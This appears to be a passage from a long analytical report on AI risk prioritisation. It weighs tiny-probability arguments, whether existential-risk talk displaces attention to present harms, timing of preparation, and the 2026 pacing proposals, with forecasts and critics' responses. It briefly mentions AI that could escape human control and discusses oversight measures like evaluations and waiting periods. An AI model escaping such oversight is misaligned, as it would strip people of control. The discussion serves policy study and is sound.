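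The third response is to say that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This gives up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Without that principle, there may be no best option, since every option could be worse than some other. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this response.

### An event that may be only years away

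The forecasts that put a chance of tens of percent on very capable AI within a few years do not involve tiny probabilities like that of the mugger's promise. But they estimate the chance that such AI arrives, not the chance that it causes a catastrophe. If its arrival would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, as Ord guesses, the overall risk is still several percent. Someone who instead guessed one in a billion would face the problem of tiny probabilities again, however soon AI arrived.

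The chance that one person's contribution prevents a disaster is also much smaller than the chance of the disaster. If the $10 billion AI safety programme had a one-in-65,000 chance of preventing a disaster, which is Shulman and Thornley's break-even point, a $1,000 share would have about a one-in-650-billion chance of making the difference. If every donor ignored chances that small, nobody would fund the programme. It makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole. People wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of a fatal crash is much lower than one in 65,000. The stakes are also limited to the lives of people in this century, so imagining a larger future doesn't strengthen the case.

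Fading matters less over a few years. At Tarsney's rate of 1% a year, 95% of an expected effect is left after five years. But the effects of some work on AI may fade much faster. For example, a government may repeal a safety rule, or new technology may make it irrelevant. If such events occur at a rate of 20% a year, only 37% of the rule's expected effect is left after five years. Thorstad acknowledges that his argument hardly applies to benefits for people now alive.

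Complex cluelessness remains a problem even for near events. Knowing that AI will probably arrive soon does not help anyone judge whether a particular grant, law or delay would make it safer. But people who work on a near event can find out whether they were wrong. If a safety technique fails or a law speeds up the wrong kind of research, a funder or government may see this within a few years and change course.

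All of these objections apply to the claim that what people do about AI now will determine how the next million years go. The claim assumes that the effects will last and that later risks will stay low, and it may also depend on giving great weight to very unlikely futures. AI matters more to people alive today if it arrives sooner, but an earlier arrival is not evidence for any of these assumptions.

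## Judging whether attention to distant prospects neglects present harms

Work on a distant risk may do some good and still be a poor use of resources. Many critics argue that speculation about future AI draws people and money away from harms AI already causes. Philosophers had much the same dispute about nanotechnology some years earlier.

### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticised a pattern in debates about using technology to remove human limits. A writer starts with a possibility, for example that science could one day stop ageing. The writer then draws a conclusion about the present, for example that anyone who questions the research is complicit in murder. The conclusion holds only if the research can succeed, but by the end the writer treats success as a fact.

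Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource and thought ethicists were wasting it. While they discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation. It relieved tremors and depression, but it also gave a device a disturbing influence over patients' movements and moods.

He also distrusted exponential trends. In 2002, paralysed patients could spell out words through a link between brain and computer at 2 bits a minute. Four years later they could manage 40, or about five letters. Workshop notes suggested that a similar rate of progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling by concentration, however fast, isn't a step towards transmitting thoughts. There is a similar question about whether growth in METR's task horizons is a step towards AI doing open-ended research.

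Nordmann accepted concern about global warming, because people had first checked that the trend was real and didn't have to assume any scientific breakthrough. Nick Bostrom had argued that human-level AI by 2050 deserved attention because nobody could be sure it wouldn't happen, and Nordmann rejected that argument. But he thought a scenario was a fair subject if it guided research that someone was already funding. By that standard AGI is now a fair subject, because large companies are spending heavily to build it. Claims about what AGI would do, such as escape human control, still depend on a further assumption.

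The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that ethicists who avoided speculative scenarios would leave scientists without guidance and abandon some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, they should concentrate on whatever produces the most value, and a severe enough outcome can justify preparation even if it is very unlikely. One way to apply her principle is to multiply three quantities:

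expected good = chance of the harm × size of the harm × share of it that the work prevents

A 1% chance of harm to a million people counts as much as certain harm to 10,000. But if the same effort would prevent 5% of the certain harm or only 0.5% of the possible harm, it would do ten times as much good directed at the certain harm. Roache's principle therefore doesn't automatically favour distant prospects. Applying it also requires estimates that are often guesses, and it has the problems described earlier when the chances are very small.

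### The argument applied to AI

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version in a February 2015 interview. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away and saw no productive way to work on it so far ahead. He worried more about jobs. According to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017), he later argued that people were using hype about evil AI to hide the more serious problem of job losses.

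In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" had criticised large language models, replied within days. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they wrote that the letter ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do.

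A few months later, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes it at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) to dispute it.

These critics make four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

| Claim | Who makes it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is too unlikely or too far off | Ng | Forecasts and measurements of AI progress |
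| Discussing it crowds out present harms | Gebru and colleagues, *Nature* | Changes in public concern, budgets and laws |
| The discussion serves AI companies | *Nature* | Investment, lobbying and regulation |
| It gives too few people control of the agenda | Gebru and colleagues, *Nature* | Who takes part in decisions |

### Whether the danger is too remote

Ng's comparison made sense for an event centuries away, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who are far from the most aggressive forecasters, give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050. His doubt about whether anyone could do useful work is also much less justified now that researchers can test their ideas on capable AI systems. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can still argue that society has time to adapt.

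Price replies to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual chance at about 1 in 100. For AI that might kill everyone, Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be sure the danger was that small, especially when leading AI scientists disagreed.

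This is a strong argument against dismissing the risk, but a poor guide to how much attention the risk deserves. Many imagined disasters would meet such a low standard, and nobody can work on all of them.

Other causes also compete for the same attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about AI catastrophe would strengthen the case for work on poverty, global health, climate change and AI's immediate harms. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction therefore has a reason to reduce spending on preventing it, even if that spending takes nothing from AI ethics.

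### Whether one worry displaces another

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the crowding-out claim with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read none as a control. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

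The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If worry were a fixed sum, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed:

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
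| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The fall in rated impact is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger June study didn't reproduce it. Only the February increase was clearly significant after the same correction. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

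*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats this result as proof that the distraction claim is false. It also quotes Hoes's announcement of the paper, in which she dismisses existential scenarios as "sci-fi doom", so she had no obvious wish to defend people who worry about such scenarios.

But the experiments can't show what happens to budgets or legislation. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. A foundation with a fixed budget, or a parliament with a few days for AI bills, has to choose among risks. Five headlines may also affect people differently from years of news coverage.

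### Budgets, research and laws

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little sign that concern about existential risk had crowded out institutions' attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Judging by internet searches, interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and foundations continued to fund organisations that work on it.

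Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 fits the critics' account better, because three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting would naturally concentrate on global problems. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their examples end in 2024, and none of this evidence shows how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

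The share of funding that goes to present harms can fall even when the amount doesn't. Suppose present harms receive $80 million a year and long-term risks $20 million. If new donors give another $40 million for long-term risks, the share for present harms falls from 80% to 57%, but their budget is unchanged. If existing donors move the $40 million from present harms instead, that budget falls by half, to $40 million. Finding out whether long-term risks have drawn money away from present harms therefore requires tracing where the additional money came from.

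Research output provides another partial test. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by the terms used in them, classing 45% as purely about safety, 46% as purely about ethics and the rest as mixed. Safety research hasn't replaced ethics research at these conferences, though ethics research might have grown faster without it.

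Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. If few researchers move between the two fields, competition is more likely to affect grants, jobs and new students than the time of established specialists. But the fields are less separate than they appear from collaborations alone, since about half of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both.

### Companies' interests and control of the agenda

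*Nature*'s editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that a company warning of extinction would probably attract more regulation.

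People with commercial interests have argued on both sides. Ng worked for an AI company when he made the Mars comparison, and Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when he said AI's current problems deserved full attention. These interests are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't make it false.

The objection about who controls the agenda is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on the danger being unlikely. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has at least as much reason to care who makes the decisions as someone who doesn't. Gebru and colleagues want people whom AI already affects to have a say, such as gig workers, artists and the workers who filter disturbing outputs. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and civil society groups joined technology executives in signing the best-known statement on extinction risk. But those signatures don't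 give gig workers any influence over policy.

### Critics' positions in 2025 and 2026

Some critics of existential-risk claims have not changed their position. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that these claims have no empirical support and distract from surveillance and concentrated power. It adds that policymakers are wasting money on controls that nobody can design until the dangerous AI exists. That objection is too sweeping, since METR could already examine Anthropic's unreleased models for signs that they were speeding up AI research. Other sceptics have changed their views, including Kapoor and Narayanan, who now take automated AI research seriously.

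*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the narrower complaint that safety testers who look for dramatic events or single bad answers can miss harms that build up over long use. It calls this trajectory neglect. A chatbot might give no unacceptable answer in any test and still harm someone who relies on it for a year. The paper doesn't rank such harms above extinction, and testers could address them by adding longer studies without giving up their work on catastrophes.

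It also applies a demanding standard to gradual harms, requiring testers to name a bad outcome and show how it relates to AI use. A change in a user's beliefs isn't enough, because advice is often meant to change them, and studies of AI companions over a week found momentary reductions in loneliness. Some present harms are therefore uncertain too, and need evidence just as distant ones do.

### Shared measures and real trade-offs

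Some work addresses both present harms and distant prospects. Roytburg and Miller note that ethicists who want transparent decisions and safety researchers who study the inner workings of models both need to understand how models reach their answers. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the pause letter's call for watermarking, which helps people recognise synthetic media. Today's decisions about technology can also restrict later choices, which Price cites as another reason to consider the present and the future together.

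Campaigners on extinction risk may also gain from talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action.

But many projects serve only one aim. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that studies of labour conditions and the environment are much more common in AI ethics, while most attempts to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings belong to AI safety. A grant for one kind of research doesn't fund the other. Swoboda and colleagues, who think the distraction argument largely fails, accept that removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms while doing little about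 existential risk.

The two aims can also conflict directly. Gebru and colleagues want companies to publish how they build their models so that outsiders can hold them to account. But those details could help other developers move faster, and Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for this reason. A regulator who requires full disclosure makes present harms easier to investigate but may bring more powerful AI sooner.

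## Choosing what to do now and what to leave for later

People who agree on which risks deserve attention can still disagree about when to act. A parliament that passes a law this year may address the wrong danger, but waiting ten years may leave it too late. A probability distribution over arrival dates helps with this choice, but only alongside estimates of how long each measure takes, the drawbacks of starting early and how easy the measure is to reverse.

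### The Collingridge dilemma

When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what it will do to society. By the time its effects are clear, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980), and later writers named it after him. For example, city planners in 1900 could have restricted cars easily, but few could have foreseen suburbs that people can reach only by car.

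Some AI rules that would once have seemed sensible would already be outdated. In 2020 a cautious legislator might have regulated only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3 took. According to Kaplan, such a rule would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. But waiting until 2026 would have meant regulating products that more than a billion people use.

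*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. Regulators need to know which interventions would reduce a risk and what other effects they would have. They also need technical skill, administrative staff, legal authority and political support. A government can start to build much of this capacity before it knows which harm will matter most, so the dilemma is less strict than it appears. Collingridge wanted people to favour decisions that they could easily correct once they had learned more. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

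### Lead time

Suppose an early arrival of transformative AI would cause a loss of 100, in any unit, and some preparation would avert 10% of it. The preparation has to start now to be ready in time, and starting now costs 1 more than starting later. It is worth starting now if:

chance of early arrival × loss × share averted > extra cost of starting early

If the chance of early arrival is 20%, the expected benefit is 2, which is twice the extra cost. If the chance is 5%, the expected benefit is 0.5, so it is better to wait. The break-even point is 10%, so a government could have good reason to start even if it thinks early arrival is unlikely.

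What counts as "early" depends on the lead time, or how long the preparation takes. Starting now instead of later makes a difference only if AGI arrives after the work would be finished with an immediate start but before it would be finished with a delayed one. The table gives the chance of this under the two invented models from the earlier averaging example, assuming a choice between starting at the end of 2026 and waiting four or five years.

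| Time the work takes | When AGI has to arrive for an early start to help | Fast model | Equal weights | Slow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2027–2030 | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Four years | 2031–2035 | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Nine years | 2036–2040 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Someone who trusts the fast model has a very strong reason to do quick work now. But they have no more reason to start a nine-year project than someone who trusts the slow model, because under the fast model transformative AI will probably arrive before the project is finished. This calculation treats unfinished work as worthless, which undervalues research that produces useful results along the way.

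### Keeping options open

Some choices are much easier to reverse than others. A company that delays publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can still publish them next year, but once it has published them, it can't recall the copies.

A forecaster can estimate the value of being able to choose later. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI development will become dangerous. Slowing it down would avert a loss of 10 if it does, but would cause a loss of 4 either way. Slowing down today has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so it would be a mistake. Now suppose that tests will reveal the danger in time to act, and that governments will have the tools to slow development. They would slow it only in the dangerous case, so the expected value is 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8. It would be worth spending up to 1.8 on the tools, even though it isn't worth using them yet.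 If the tests would catch the danger only half the time, the tools are worth 0.9. If the evidence would come too late to act on, they are worth nothing.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Someone could sign this without believing that anyone should slow down now. In comments published with the letter, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever wrote that people have to build the tools before they need them, and Shengjia Zhao warned that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

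### Which work to do first

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considered which kinds of work are best done early. One effect, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong danger, that they chose the wrong approach or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Four other effects favour an early start:

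- Course setting: changing direction helps more if it happens before people have gone far the wrong way.
- Self-improvement: people who learn a skill early have longer to use it, and the same is true of an organisation that becomes more efficient.
- Growth: money and supporters can bring in more money and supporters.
- Serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, and extra staff can't do the later stages first.

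Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He concluded that people should first build general resources and a good sense of direction, and research particular risks later. Specific research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as it would be later. He made an exception for early research that attracts other academics to the subject or helps establish whether a risk is credible.

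This advice assumed that the main risks from AI were decades away. Ord expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years off, based on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. He suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. At 20% growth a year, one hour would take about 25 years to become a hundred, and would become only two and a half in five years.

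Ord also recommended giving more weight to general work over the following decade, which ended in 2024. Nearsightedness is now a weaker objection too, since researchers can test safety methods on capable models. By his reasoning, the balance should therefore have moved a long way towards specific work, unless AGI is still decades away.

### Early dates and long projects

People who plan around early dates often argue that their work would do more good if AI came soon, because less time would remain and fewer people would have prepared. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, work that helps only in that case is the better choice only if it would be more than four times as effective as work that helps only if AI arrives late. That is possible if hardly anyone has started, but an early arrival may also leave too little time for new work to have any effect.

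In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He compares officials who plan only for their preferred date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that people who already specialise in AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more.

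His example is a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning shows how much better a five-year project has to be than the best quick alternative:

| Forecast | Chance that AI arrives first | How many times better the long project has to be |
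|---|---|---|
| Slow model | About 10% | 1.1 |
| Ord | 20% | 1.25 |
| Equal weights | About 35% | 1.5 |
| Fast model | About 60% | 2.5 |

Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a long project can still be the best choice even under the fast model. But he expects AI safety to become less neglected over time, which makes direct work today more valuable. If that doubled its value, his own figure would rise from 1.25 to 2.5. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after these adjustments.

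Ignoring the possibility that transformative AI arrives late can mean passing up long projects that would achieve a lot. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord also describes meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These successes show what is possible more than what is typical, because many other long projects must have achieved little.

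A late arrival would also happen in a very different world. By 2035 other companies might lead the field, China might have a strong chip industry of its own, and voters might be much more hostile to AI. Work that depends on today's officials and companies would lose much of its value, while trained researchers and established institutions could adapt. Advocates who staked their reputations on an early date may also have less influence by then.

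### Commitments triggered by evidence

A company or government can promise today to take a particular step if a measurement crosses a stated threshold. It then has to act only if the evidence appears, and people who disagree about dates can support the same promise. Erdil, whose median estimate for full automation is more than a decade away, might expect AI to take years to reach a threshold for fully automated AI research, while Kokotajlo would expect AI to reach it in 2027.

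Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is hard to apply in practice, because METR's estimate that progress has doubled is too uncertain to establish whether the company has already crossed it. A promise that depends on such an uncertain measurement also has to specify who decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and what happens while people disagree.

Measurement also takes time. METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks, and at twice the old pace, AI makes about five months of ordinary progress in that time. If a safety measure takes a year to put in place, the threshold has to be low enough that AI crosses it a year before the measure is needed, even at the faster pace. A lower threshold will cause more false alarms, which is a reason to have it trigger easy steps, such as extra testing, and to keep more demanding ones for stronger evidence.

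In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains the AI Futures Project's doubts about having a regulator block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. The group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can probably count chips more reliably than it can judge whether a model is safe, though better algorithms would let companies do more within the cap.

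### The pacing plan of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Lifland quote most of the details:

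- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
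- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely. He also wants strong export controls on chips so that a slower pace at home doesn't let China catch up.

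Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he would postpone the training further if necessary.

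The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |

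The group estimates that a six-week pause in pretraining delays progress by only a few days, because researchers can keep improving algorithms and experimenting with the models they already have. It thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A comment under StanislavKrym's post also points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which might slow it down more than the pause does.

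Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days, since he is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in a race and the project is estimating how much it postpones dangerous AI. The delay does very little to slow progress, but it is reasonable as preparation because it gives Anthropic's security staff six weeks to protect the next model.

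A waiting period causes a delay longer than the period itself because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even 126 days is only about a third of a year, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. Their result isn't independent support for the project's own figures, because both come from essentially the same model. That model had also assigned a very low probability to the acceleration METR later found.

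The AI Futures Project thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, it would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The plan has a much larger downside if AI was never going to be dangerous, or if a rival uses the pause to catch up.

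Legislation also takes time. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House but there were no new laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they passed. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, a law that takes two years would come after it.

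### Incumbents, liability and resilience

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would make regulation serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that testing and audits are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb but the makers of many small, specialised models can't. If compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million would spend half.

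Lawmakers could reduce this problem by exempting small developers, and Amodei's principles are aimed at frontier models. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those people can download and modify, so an exemption would leave some of the risk in place. The objection also applies to some proposals more than others. A waiting period hurts the leading company most, because it has to hold back its best model while rivals catch up. A limit on the pace of the whole industry could instead protect the leaders from challengers.

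Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, writes that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval. Under product liability, companies pay for harm their products cause. This works well when dates are uncertain because nobody has to forecast anything, and it costs little if AI turns out to be safe. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but can't ensure safety by itself. He is much less confident than Amodei that careful companies can make the risks very small.

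Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put institutional reform first, and call society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. For instance, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from cyberattacks by people as well as by AI. Such steps are useful whenever AI arrives, so starting them early wastes little. In the lead-time example, the extra cost of 1 would fall close to zero. These steps also don't require anyone to measure how fast AI is improving.

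The weakness of this approach is that it is slow. These writers expect AI to have its effects only as fast as people and organisations change, which would give institutions years to adapt. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, most reforms that begin now will be unfinished when AI can take over AI research. A hospital's backup system is also little protection against an AI that nobody can control. Pacing could give these reforms another two to five months, but a hospital or government department usually needs years to reorganise.
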